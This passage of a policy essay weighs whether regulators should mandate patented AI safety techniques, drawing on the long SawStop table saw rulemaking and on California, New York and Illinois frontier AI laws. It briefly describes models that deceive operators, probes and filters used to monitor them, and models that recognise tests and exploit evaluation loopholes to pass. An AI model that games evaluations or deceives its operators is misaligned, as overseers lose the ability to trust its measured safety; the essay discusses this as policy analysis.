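# Should regulators mandate AI safety techniques that a single company owns?

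## Who can own a safety technique, and what a regulator can require

A safety technique is a method, device or piece of software that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a product. For AI systems, safety techniques include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using programs to screen what it writes. The companies that build the largest models do much of the research on these techniques, and what they find can become their property. A company may patent a technique, keep it secret, or let others use it only on its own terms. A government that wants every developer to use such a technique therefore has to decide what to do about its owner, meaning the company that can stop others from using it, legally or in practice.

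Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that cuts how often its models deceive their operators from one task in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Its four main rivals have nothing as good, and their models are also used in hospitals, banks and power companies. If a regulator orders all five companies to use the method, the four rivals must get it from a competitor, at whatever price that competitor sets. If the regulator gives the rivals the method, the laboratory has less reason to develop another. If the regulator does nothing, most of the danger remains. A US federal agency faced this problem with a physical product when it spent about two decades considering whether to require a table saw brake for which one company, SawStop, held the patents.

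### Four ways to hold a technique

What the four rivals may do without permission depends on how the laboratory holds its method.

A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention, usually lasting 20 years from filing. To get one, the laboratory would have to describe its method publicly, in enough detail for a skilled engineer to carry it out. It could then sue a rival that used the method, generally even if the rival had developed it independently. It could ask the court for money or for an injunction, which is an order to stop selling products that use the method. Or it could license the method to the rival in exchange for a royalty, which is a payment for permission to use it.

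A patent leaves rivals free to achieve the same result with a different method. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a study of how companies protect their AI research, point out that a patent can be enforced only in the country that granted it. They add that a 2011 American statute and the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* made broad software patents harder to obtain and enforce. Claims to training methods that amount to a series of mathematical steps are the most likely to face this difficulty.

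The laboratory could instead keep the technique as a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its holder keeps it confidential. The laboratory could sue if an employee took the training method to a rival, but not if the rival worked it out independently. The protection has no fixed term, but it can end if someone posts the method online. Trade secrets are harder for regulators to deal with than patents, because officials cannot require a method they are unable to describe, and describing it in a public rule would destroy the secret. Outsiders also do not know how much of their AI research companies keep secret. Calvin and Leung left trade secrets out of their analysis because the information was so hard to get.

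Copyright protects the laboratory's code for the method, but it doesn't stop a rival who understands the method from writing a new program that does the same thing. Copyright matters more when an owner wants to share the code, because the owner can attach conditions to the permission to copy it. In an example from Calvin and Leung, Facebook tried to add a term to the license for React, its popular open-source software, that would have ended users' licenses if they sued Facebook over patents. Facebook dropped the plan after developers objected.

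A laboratory can use contracts to require its staff and partners to keep a safety technique confidential. It can also sell the technique as an online service without handing over the code, much as Amazon offered its image recognition software, Rekognition, only on its own cloud. These contracts don't bind a rival that hasn't signed one, but the rival also has no access to whatever the laboratory keeps confidential.

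Making a technique work also takes know-how, practical knowledge that is often missing from the patent or the paper. For a training method, it might include which examples to use, in what order, and how to tell early that a run is going wrong. Companies keep know-how as a trade secret, or it exists only in their engineers' heads. A rival with a full patent license but no know-how might need months to match the company's result, and might never match it. Requiring a company to license its patent is therefore a much smaller demand than requiring it to teach others how to use the technique.

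Companies mix these forms. Calvin and Leung write that the most common strategy among leading AI developers in 2020 was to accumulate patents while publishing research and giving away code. They explain the patents mostly as a deterrent, since a company with a large portfolio can countersue. Google, which had more than 50,000 active patents, described its AI patents as defensive. Companies published because researchers prefer employers that let them, and gave away tools to draw customers to their paid cloud services. No law then required anyone to use a particular patented AI method. A mandate would make the patent on that method much more valuable, and an owner that had never enforced it might start to.

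### The main kinds of technique, and whether outsiders can see them

If outsiders cannot tell whether a company uses a technique, the technique's owner cannot identify infringers to sue, and inspectors cannot enforce a rule requiring its use.

Training methods change the model itself. Developers may, for instance, reward a model for honest answers or train it on written examples of good conduct. The result is a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, with no readable record of the steps that produced them. Someone who can only converse with the model sees its behavior, which several different methods could have produced. The hypothetical laboratory would therefore have good reason to prefer secrecy, because a patent would disclose the method to its rivals and the laboratory would have little means of detecting whether they used it. Proof of use would have to come from training code,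 logs or employees, and normally only a court or an auditor with access could get those.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read a user's request or the model's answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for requests about weapons among other things, are an example. The developer can hold copyright in the code, keep the filter's weights and training examples secret, and perhaps patent the general scheme. An outsider can partly detect a filter by sending forbidden requests. An answer that breaks off in the middle suggests that a separate program stopped it, but a refusal could come from either a filter or the model itself, since a well-trained model also declines such requests. Unlike a training method, a filter sits outside the model, so its owner could sell it to a rival as a finished component or run it for the rival as a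 service.

Watermarks are hidden patterns in text, images or sound that mark them as the work of an AI system, and some laws on AI-generated media already call for marking of this general type. In one common design for text, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two groups at each step, and the generator favors one group too slightly for a reader to notice. A detector that has the key checks whether the favored words appear more often than they would by chance. A company can publish or patent the scheme as long as it keeps the key secret. Of the four kinds, this is the easiest to verify from outside, given a detector, because watermarks are designed to be detected.

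A developer can inspect the activity inside a model while it works. It might train a small program, called a probe, to recognize the internal pattern that appears when the model states something it represents as false. Copyright covers the probe's code, and a patent might cover the method. The developer may publish the general approach and keep its own probes secret. Inspection need not change the model's answers, so an outsider cannot detect it. A probe built for one model also will not usually work on another without fresh training, so a rival would need the know-how to build its own probes, and a copy of the developer's would be of little help.

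### Naming the technique or naming the result

The two basic kinds of technical rules are design standards, which name the technique to be used, and performance standards, which set a result and leave the technique to the maker. A building code that requires stairwell doors of solid oak five centimeters thick is a design standard, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. If the code instead required the door to hold back a fire for an hour in a test furnace, it would be a performance standard, and builders could use oak, steel or anything else that passed.

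If a design standard allowed only one design of fire door and one company owned that design, every builder would need the company's permission to build. A performance standard that required doors to pass a furnace test would let builders use a different door, provided one passed. If no other door passed, builders would still need the owner's permission, as they would under the design standard.

A design standard would require every developer to train its models with the laboratory's method, while a performance standard would set a maximum rate of deception on an agreed test. The furnace has no exact counterpart in AI, however. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in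 evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would meet the performance standard.

### What AI law requires now

Three American states have passed safety laws for the most powerful models. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

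The three laws share most of their wording. Each applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Each addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped to make a weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, and the laws reach developers anywhere whose models people in those states can use.

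The core duty is to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Many companies had already written one voluntarily; Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated theirs in 2025. The table draws on the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

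| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Developer may black out trade secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes, except from the auditor |
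| Safety technique that developers must use | None | None | None |

None of the three laws names a safety technique. The closest they come is a list of ten subjects that the framework must cover. The central one is worded only as "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", and another is the security of unreleased model weights, also with no method specified. The laws don't set a performance standard in the strict sense either, since they fix no failure rate that a model must stay below. John Bailey defends this restraint in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

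These laws could still give a particular technique legal force in two ways. First, a developer's framework must describe how it approaches national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body wrote the laboratory's method into a standard, every large developer would have to address it, but could probably comply by explaining why it had not adopted the method. Second, a developer that promises in its framework to use a technique must then use it. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for failing to follow the framework can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The developer can drop the commitment by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

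The laws also largely preserve trade secrecy. A developer that redacts a trade secret must say in general terms what it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. In Illinois the auditor may read the full text, but the developer can forbid copying and note-taking, and the state receives the audit report with the secrets removed. An official could therefore learn that the laboratory had cut deception a hundredfold without learning how. New York's new AI office may write further rules, but the additions the act specifies concern reporting and publication, and are hard to read as a power to prescribe a training method.

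No federal statute fills the gap. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* described Congress in June 2026 as stalled on the subject, and Crowell & Moring describe a voluntary federal regime for frontier models, based on an executive order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state laws "a de facto national compliance standard".

A regulator that did have the power to act on the laboratory's discovery could give any of five answers:

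- It could require the technique as it stands and leave the owner to set its own terms.
- It could require only the result and let each developer find its own way there.
- It could require the technique and oblige the owner to license it, either through a promise of fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms or through a compulsory license, which the state grants without the owner's consent.
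- It could make the technique free for every developer to use.
- It could decline to impose any mandate.

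## The table saw rule, 2003 to 2025

The closest precedent is an American rule on table saws that never took effect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household products, wanted to require a safety result without specifying how to achieve it. But the company SawStop held more than 100 patents related to the best-known technique, and the rule's supporters and opponents argued for years over whether anyone else could legally meet the requirement.

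A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into the blade by hand. Every saw comes with a guard, but some cuts can't be made with it on, and many users leave it off altogether. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the last and fullest version of the proposal, CPSC estimated that emergency departments treated about 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, including 2,800 amputations. The guard was off in 89% of the cases.

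### The brake, the failed licenses and the petition

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics and a woodworking hobby, developed the brake in 1999. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (2017) describes how Gass tried it first on hot dogs and then on his own finger.

The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly disturbs the signal, but the human body conducts electricity, so the signal changes when skin touches a tooth. The saw then jams an aluminum block into the spinning blade, which stops in less than five milliseconds, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The user gets only a nick but has to buy a new brake cartridge, at about $95, and usually a new blade. Wet lumber and aluminum also conduct electricity, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them, which turns off the protection.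 Regulators use the term "active injury mitigation" for any system that detects a hand at the blade and stops or retracts the blade within milliseconds.

Gass spent several years trying to license the brake to table saw manufacturers, and none of them took it. The manufacturers blame his terms. The Power Tool Institute, their trade group, says in *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* that SawStop wanted 8% of the retail value of every saw with the brake, along with conditions unrelated to safety. In a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. suggested that manufacturers feared lawsuits, because once a company sold a safer saw, people injured on its other saws could ask why those lacked the brake. Both explanations could be true, and neither side has published the offers that would show which mattered more.

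On April 15, 2003, Gass and his partners petitioned CPSC to require this kind of protection. They proposed that a saw cut a person no deeper than an eighth of an inch when the hand approached at one foot per second. Adler stressed that the proposal didn't specify a device. It still served the petitioners' interests, because companies that had turned down a license would need a way to comply, and SawStop had the only one available.

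In November 2004 the partners began selling their own saws. A company that only licenses an invention earns more when other companies sell more products containing it, but SawStop was now also competing with the companies that would need its licenses, so granting a license could reduce its own sales. The Power Tool Institute quotes a later court filing in which Gass wrote that the company had in recent years "declined various offers to license our technology."

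### A rival saw, and a rule proposed without it

CPSC took eight years to act on the petition. Adler attributes part of the delay to changes in the agency's membership and a period when it had too few commissioners to vote. In October 2011, CPSC published an advance notice, the first formal step toward a rule, and received about 1,600 comments. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic on the Commission's Proposed Mandatory Rule* (2017) reports that 92% of them opposed a mandatory rule.

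A private standard could have made the federal rule unnecessary. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes the voluntary safety standard for table saws, put active injury mitigation to a ballot in 2015 and 2016. The proposal failed both times, although CPSC staff had written in support. The Power Tool Institute points out that UL had asked SawStop in 2014 which of its patents a company would need in order to comply, and that SawStop declined to answer. Adler denied that patents were the reason the ballots failed, and said the industry simply opposed the technology.

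In 2015 Bosch, a much larger company than SawStop, introduced the REAXX, a saw that protected fingers in a different way. When it sensed a hand, it fired a small explosive charge that dropped the blade below the table without damaging the blade. Each $100 cartridge could be fired twice. CPSC's staff tested both companies' saws by pushing a probe that stood in for a finger into the running blade. The two saws protected fingers about equally well. SawStop's cut the probe to a depth of 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters over eleven runs, and Bosch's cut it to 1.8 to 2.5 millimeters.

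On July 16, 2015, SawStop filed a complaint against Bosch with the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. On January 27, 2017, the trade commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents. It prohibited Bosch from importing and selling its REAXX saws in the United States, even though they met the safety test that CPSC was about to propose.

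On April 27, 2017, CPSC's commissioners voted 3–2 to propose the rule. Miller and Yarborough, in a comment from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, objected that only two manufacturers had technology that could meet the standard, and that one of them was suing to stop the other's sales.

Adler, who voted with the majority, thought the patents manageable because SawStop had made two promises. It pledged in the 2003 petition to charge no more than 8% of a saw's wholesale price, and it later pledged to license any company that asked once a rule was in force. The staff used the 8% figure to calculate that royalties would add $37 to $57 to a typical bench saw, the small portable kind, and $187 to $223 to a cabinet saw, the heaviest kind. They put the industry's total at about $30 million to $35 million a year. Stanley Black & Decker's lawyers asked for binding FRAND terms,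 which Adler said the agency had no power to impose. He conceded in a footnote that if SawStop broke its promises, the staff's analysis would probably no longer support the rule.

The promises soon became less certain. The German company TTS Tooltechnic Systems bought SawStop in July 2017. According to the Power Tool Institute, TTS's chief executive wrote to CPSC in June 2019 that SawStop had built up so many patents that it was no longer simple to say what a license should include. In 2023 CPSC wrote that it could not estimate the royalty and that small manufacturers could not be certain of getting acceptable terms.

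### The 2023 test and its figures

The commissioners voted 3–1 in October 2023 to publish a revised proposal. Under it, a saw running with its blade at full height could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimeters into a probe approaching at one meter per second. The limit was based on UL's research, which put the line between a simple cut and one needing serious medical care at four millimeters. The agency subtracted half a millimeter because the probe represents the flesh under the outer layer of skin. A finger moving at one meter per second advances a millimeter every millisecond, so a saw has very little time to react.

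The agency put injuries at 49,176 a year, combining emergency department cases with its estimate of those that doctors' offices and hospitals treated directly. It valued them at $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 each. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering accounted for 69% of the total cost, based on jury awards in product liability cases.

The agency expected the parts and redesign to add $193 to $651 to the price of a bench saw and $321 to $1,002 to the price of a larger one. Buyers would also pay for replacement cartridges, and some people would decide not to buy a saw. The agency estimated the total cost at $208 million to $401 million a year, excluding royalties, which it treated as transfers. It expected yearly sales to fall by 17% under its low cost estimates and by about 50% under its high ones. The cheapest bench saws would more than double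 in price, to $400 or more.

The agency announced a net gain of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, which is too high by its own assumptions. Its notice assumes that the technology would prevent 90% of the cost of injuries, since some people touch a blade that is coasting to a stop, switch the system off, or fall into the blade too fast. But the final calculation assumes it would prevent 100%. The table below redoes the calculation at 90%, multiplying the net benefit per saw by the number of saws the agency expected companies to sell in a year. Where a cell has two figures, the first uses the low cost estimates and the second uses the high ones.

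| Type of saw | Lifetime benefit per saw at 100% | The same at 90% | Cost per saw | Saws sold per year | Net benefit at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,503 | $3,153 | $338; $1,210 | 419,083; 219,769 | $1,180 million; $427 million |
| Contractor (mid-sized) | $5,750 | $5,175 | $531; $1,376 | 69,902; 55,115 | $325 million; $209 million |
| Cabinet | $12,865 | $11,579 | $576; $1,276 | 51,187; 46,242 | $563 million; $476 million |
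| All | | | | 540,173; 321,126 | $2.07 billion; $1.11 billion |

The corrected range is therefore about $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion, and the mistake does not threaten the case for the rule. Nor does a more pessimistic view of the brake. If it prevented only 70% of the harm and the high cost estimates were right, the net benefit would still be about $776 million a year. (The agency printed the three components of that sum as dollars per saw, when they are totals in millions.)

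Newer guards raised a more serious doubt about the rule. Since 2010 the voluntary standard had required a new modular guard, and the agency's study of 2017 injuries found that saws without it were about seven times as likely to injure someone. If that was right, injuries would fall as people replaced old saws, even if the new ones had no brake. The agency acknowledged that the rule's net benefits might be slightly negative in that case. But it doubted the finding, because the estimated number of injuries had stayed near 30,000 a year from 2010 to 2021 while the new guards spread. It also suspected that people who bought the newer saws were already more careful.

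The manufacturers answered that old saws last for decades, so the full effect had not yet appeared. The flat trend is good evidence that the new guards had not cut injuries by close to sevenfold. It does not rule out a smaller effect, particularly since the agency had no data on how much people used their saws. The Power Tool Institute cites an outside review that estimated the rule's net effect as a loss of $388 million a year.

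SawStop also supplied much of the evidence. The agency based its low estimate for bench saws on SawStop's forecast of a $150 price increase, adjusted for inflation. It was confident in the technology partly because SawStop had recorded more than 7,000 brake activations without a severe injury, and it took its figure for hand speed in an accident from a paper by Gass. SawStop had the best data because it had sold saws with the brake for almost 20 years. But it also stood to gain from the rule, and its forecasts had been optimistic. Adler had expected a SawStop bench saw to sell for around $300, and six years later the cheapest one cost $900.

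### What the agency did about the patents

Some members of the public had asked CPSC to provide an open license to the technology and ensure that prices fell as production grew. The agency replied that its statute gave it no authority to license patents or control product prices. It could set only the rule's wording and effective date.

The agency worded the proposed rule to avoid naming a device. Any system that kept the cut to 3.5 millimeters would comply, and a company could use a different probe or test method if that suited its way of sensing a hand. The agency also proposed 36 months between the final rule and its start, to give competitors time to invent alternatives. The law normally allows at most 180 days. The agency justified the exception by the state of the market, in which several companies could supply the technology but one supplier dominated.

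Trumka estimated that table saws would severely injure another 150,000 people during the three-year delay, and he wanted the rule to start as soon as 30 days after its adoption. He noted that several manufacturers had already developed a system through a joint venture, and he wrote to the companies to ask whether they were free to use it.

The joint venture did have a system, which the Power Tool Institute describes as faster than SawStop's and cheaper to reset after firing. The institute warns that a manufacturer that introduces the system must expect a patent suit costing each side at least $7 million to $10 million, and cites SawStop's action against the REAXX as an example.

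The manufacturers' main objection was that if nobody could pass the test without SawStop's patents, the agency was in effect imposing a design standard and giving one company a monopoly. The institute cited one patent, due to expire in 2026, that covers using the blade's own momentum to pull it out of the way, and others that it read as covering almost any system that reacts quickly enough, whatever the mechanism. It added that a company may not lawfully build and test prototypes that use a patented method until the patent expires. If so, rivals would have much less time than the 36 months suggested. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers* makes the same complaint about a monopoly.

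CPSC replied that a rival, the Austrian manufacturer Felder, had already found another way. Felder's saw surrounds the blade with an electrical field that senses a hand before contact. Two electromagnets hold the blade in position. When the saw detects a hand, it reverses their polarity so that they repel each other, and the blade drops below the table within milliseconds. Felder introduced the system after the 2017 proposal, which CPSC took as a sign that a rule based on results would encourage invention.

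Felder's system showed that a saw could save a finger in more than one way, but not that a second way was affordable. Felder offered it as an option on its most expensive sliding saw, at more than $25,000, while about 79% of the table saws Americans buy are bench saws, with prices starting below $140. A third system, from Altendorf, tracks the operator's hands with overhead cameras and adds more than $15,000 to the price, according to the Power Tool Institute. The agency also had not established whether these systems infringed SawStop's patents. Commissioner Peter Feldman, who cast the only vote against the 2023 proposal, complained that the agency did not know the status of most of the patents, who else held any, or on what terms their owners would license them.

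### The patent offer and the suit against Felder

In public comments, Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, supported the new proposal. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses' interests within the federal government, called the requirements cost-prohibitive for small manufacturers.

On February 28, 2024, SawStop tried to remove the patent objection by promising to dedicate US Patent 9,724,840 to the public, which would let anyone use the invention without paying. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said in the announcement that opponents had identified this patent as "their key obstacle to offering safer saws" (SawStop, 2024).

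SawStop would dedicate the patent only on the day the rule took effect, which under the proposal was three years after its adoption. The offer also covered only that one patent. At a CPSC hearing that month, commissioners asked Howard whether SawStop would license its other patents on fair and reasonable terms. He said he knew of none that would hinder competitors, and told them, "We are not a gatekeeper." When they pressed him again, he called the topic moot.

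Representatives Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat, and Jeff Duncan, a Republican, were unconvinced. On April 30, they introduced a bill whose title included "Preserving Woodworking Traditions" and "Blocking Government-Mandated Monopolies". According to LegiScan's *US HB8181* (2024), the bill would have barred CPSC from issuing a table saw rule until five years after a related patent had expired or become public. It went to committee and did not advance.

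In mid-May SawStop sued Felder in federal court for infringing three patents, none of which was the one it had offered to give up. Two commissioners responded within days. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) called SawStop "very much a gatekeeper". The commissioners expected the company to keep taking a hard line against competitors, and the rule therefore to cost consumers substantially more than the agency had believed.

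Felder may not have infringed any patent, but the suit hurt the rule either way. CPSC had cited Felder as its evidence that competitors could find their own way to comply, and any smaller company thinking of trying now had to budget for a court case. The suit also undercut Howard's assurance, given about three months earlier, that the other patents would hinder nobody.

### What stopped the rule

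Feldman became acting chairman in 2025. On August 20 the agency announced that it would withdraw the table saw proposal, along with several others. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) cited unnecessary costs, restricted consumer choice, and reduced competition and innovation as general reasons for dropping them. Dziak left the agency two days later. By then Feldman alone could take steps that usually need a majority of commissioners, including publishing rulemaking actions, according to Product Safety Letter's *Delegations of Commission Authorities Were to Feldman* (2025).

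The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, backed the decision on September 16 in a letter to the White House budget director. Andrew Ferguson (2025) described the rule as the work of "the sole patent holder", which he said had used rulemaking to eliminate competition. He noted in a footnote that he was writing for himself and not for the other FTC commissioners. He wrote after CPSC had announced its decision, so the letter cannot have caused it. "Sole patent holder" is an overstatement, since Bosch, Felder and the joint venture had developed their own systems. The dispute was over whether they could use these systems without infringing SawStop's patents. The National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* replied that the rule was technology neutral and that calling it anticompetitive insulted the people the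 rule would have protected.

The formal withdrawal took effect on September 29. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's decision not to issue a final rule.

The change of administration best explains the timing. SawStop's patents were just as much of a problem in 2017 and 2023, when a majority of commissioners voted to go ahead. Feldman opposed the rule in both 2023 and 2025, but by 2025 he was in charge. On the same day, the agency also dropped proposals on off-highway vehicles and aerosol dusters, and it mentioned no patent problem with either. New leaders who wanted fewer rules might well have abandoned this one even if every patent had expired.

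That does not explain why the rule was still unfinished 22 years after the petition. Some of the delay was administrative. The agency lacked a quorum for a time, and its staff's injury surveys in 2007–2008 and 2014–2015 proved unreliable. The rest came from persistent opposition, much of it about money and choice. In his 2017 dissent, Mohorovic mostly argued that adults who understand the danger of a spinning blade may decide for themselves whether to pay for protection. He raised the risk of a monopoly only near the end.

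The agency's figures support his order of priorities. In 2017 its staff expected SawStop's royalty to add $37 to $57 to the price of a bench saw. In 2023 they expected the parts and redesign to add $193 to $651, before any royalty. Free patents would have removed only the royalty, and the price of a $150 saw would still have more than doubled. This comparison probably understates what ownership cost buyers, because it assumes SawStop would have kept its 8% pledge. A company that refused licenses or charged what it liked could have raised prices much further. Open competition might also have lowered the cost of the parts.

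Ownership of the technology kept Bosch's saw, the one rival product close to an ordinary bench saw in size, off the American market. It also led the agency to propose a three-year delay and left the staff unable to say what a license would cost. And it gave opponents an argument that people who favored safer saws could accept. *Gluesenkamp Perez, Duncan Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Lower-Cost Table Saws* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, presents the bill as a defense of both cheap saws and competition. Godoy, reporting for Reuters, attributed the resistance in Congress to one manufacturer's ownership of the technology. Discussing the withdrawals later in *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*, Feldman faulted the vehicle rules for duplicating voluntary standards and the table saw rule for risking "a government-sanctioned monopoly".

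If CPSC takes up the rule again, it will have to publish a new proposal. Some of SawStop's patents have expired, but the Power Tool Institute says several broad ones last into the 2030s.

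## The case for requiring the technique even while one company owns it

A regulator that requires a patented technique without limiting the patent accepts that one company will profit from the rule, perhaps enormously. Supporters can admit that this is unfair, but they argue that it harms the public less than the injuries that would continue while the regulator looked for a fairer arrangement.

### Who bears the harm, and what waiting costs

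A woodworker who buys a saw without a brake mostly risks his own fingers, which is why Mohorovic could argue that adults should decide for themselves. But insurers and employers pay some of the cost of medical care and lost work, which the CPSC estimates at about $1.2 billion a year, or 31% of the total cost of table saw injuries.

Most of the harm from AI could fall on people who had no part in buying it. A hospital that buys a model trained without the laboratory's method mainly risks its patients, but a model that helps someone attack a power grid harms people who have never used it. Buyers will pay for the safety they need themselves but have little reason to pay to protect strangers, so a developer that spends heavily on protecting strangers may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawsuits correct this only if the victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to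 compensate them. Neither is likely in a disaster of the size the state laws describe.

CPSC's figures also give an estimate of the harm from each year a rule is delayed. The agency expected Americans to buy about 651,000 table saws a year without a rule. In 2017 there were about 559 injuries for every 100,000 bench saws in use, 951 for every 100,000 contractor saws and 306 for every 100,000 cabinet saws. These saws last an average of 10, 17 and 24 years, respectively. At those rates, the saws sold in a single year would injure about 46,000 people before they wore out, and a brake would make most of those injuries minor. The estimate is too high if the newer guards work better than CPSC believed, because the injury rates cover old and new saws together.

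An AI developer can replace a model for all its customers at once, while saws stay in use after they are sold. Delaying a requirement by a year therefore creates less lasting danger with AI than with saws. Models whose weights anyone can download are an exception, since nobody can recall the copies. But waiting for a patent to expire makes even less sense for AI than for saws. A patent filed today could last until the 2040s, and by then developers will probably have abandoned both the method and the kind of model it was made for.

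### When a royalty is only a transfer

CPSC left royalties out of the rule's costs, following the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. A $50 royalty on a saw moves money from the buyer to the patent owner, which economists call a transfer. It doesn't use up resources that could have produced something else, as parts, labor and redesign do.

Miller and Yarborough agreed that the fee is a transfer, but pointed out that it still costs the consumers who pay it and that the rule would make manufacturers fund a competitor. Both points are correct, and they concern who ought to pay. A separate weakness of the transfer argument is that a higher price also stops some people from buying.

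CPSC's sales estimates show roughly how many. Without a rule, the agency expected Americans to buy 517,000 bench saws a year. It expected 97,917 fewer sales if the rule added $193 to the price, and 297,231 fewer if it added $651. Between those two points, each extra dollar therefore costs about 435 sales:

(297,231 − 97,917) ÷ (651 − 193) ≈ 435

Suppose the rule adds $193 and the owner then charges a $50 royalty, which is within the range CPSC's staff expected in 2017. The royalty reduces sales by about another 21,800, from 419,083 to 397,300. The owner collects $19.9 million, which is the transfer.

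The loss to the 21,800 people who no longer buy a saw is not offset by a gain to anyone else. Each of them would have bought one at the price without the royalty, but not at $50 more. If they were willing to pay $25 more on average, their combined loss is about $0.5 million. If they hire a carpenter or give up woodworking instead, that is the whole social loss, and CPSC was right to treat the royalty as a transfer.

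CPSC acknowledged, however, that some people would keep using old saws they would otherwise have replaced. A brake on a bench saw prevents about $3,153 worth of injuries over ten years. If all 21,800 used saws without a brake for ten years, the injuries it would have prevented would cost about $69 million, more than three times what the owner collected. The actual loss is between $0.5 million and about $70 million, depending on what people do when they can't afford the new saw.

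The table repeats the calculation for higher royalties. The last row shows the most profitable royalty for an owner that earns its money from license fees and can set any price. Its income is the royalty, r, multiplied by the number of saws sold, or r × (419,083 − 435r), which peaks when r is about $480.

| Royalty per saw | Bench saws sold per year | Paid to the owner | Value lost by people who stop buying | Added injury cost if they all use saws without a brake for ten years |
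|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 397,300 | $19.9 million | $0.5 million | $69 million |
| $200 | 332,000 | $66 million | $9 million | $274 million |
| $480 | 210,200 | $101 million | $50 million | $659 million |

The value lost by people who stop buying grows with the square of the royalty, because a higher royalty drives away more people, and the additional people wanted the saw more. That loss is about a fortieth of what the owner receives at a royalty of $50 and half at $480, not counting injuries.

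The last row still offers some support for a mandate. Under CPSC's low cost estimates, the rule's net benefit for bench saws is about $1.18 billion a year with no royalty. With a $480 royalty, it would be about $500 million, even if everyone who was priced out kept an old saw. An owner that charged as much as it could would therefore eliminate more than half of the rule's net benefit, but the public would still be better off than with no rule. This conclusion depends on a straight line drawn through two estimates, and on the owner being willing to license at all. In 2017 CPSC conceded that SawStop might effectively hold a monopoly until its patents expired, and that the size of the royalty would largely determine the rule's economic effects.

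### When the payer is a competitor

Like SawStop, the laboratory competes with the companies that would need its licenses, and it might earn more by refusing them.

Suppose one of the four rivals has revenue of $10 billion a year. A 5% royalty would bring the laboratory $500 million. If the laboratory refuses a license, the mandate forces the rival to withdraw its models. If a third of the rival's business then moves to the laboratory, and the laboratory keeps 30 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains about $1 billion, twice what the royalty would bring. Without a mandate, refusing would gain the laboratory much less, because the rival could keep selling models without the method.

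CPSC foresaw a milder form of this: it expected small saw manufacturers that couldn't get acceptable license terms to leave the American market.

If the owner refuses to license the technique to a rival, no royalty changes hands, so there is no transfer. The rival's customers lose a product they preferred, and the remaining developers can raise their prices. The transfer argument works for AI only where the owner would rather collect royalties than shut its rivals out. That could happen if the owner lacked the computing capacity to serve its rivals' customers, or if it feared that driving them out would provoke government action against it, but a regulator can't count on either.

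A mandate that lets a company keep ownership of its technique would suit a secret training method poorly. It suits a filter better, particularly if the filter's owner is a specialist firm that doesn't compete with the companies that have to buy it.

### Britain's power to require accredited technology

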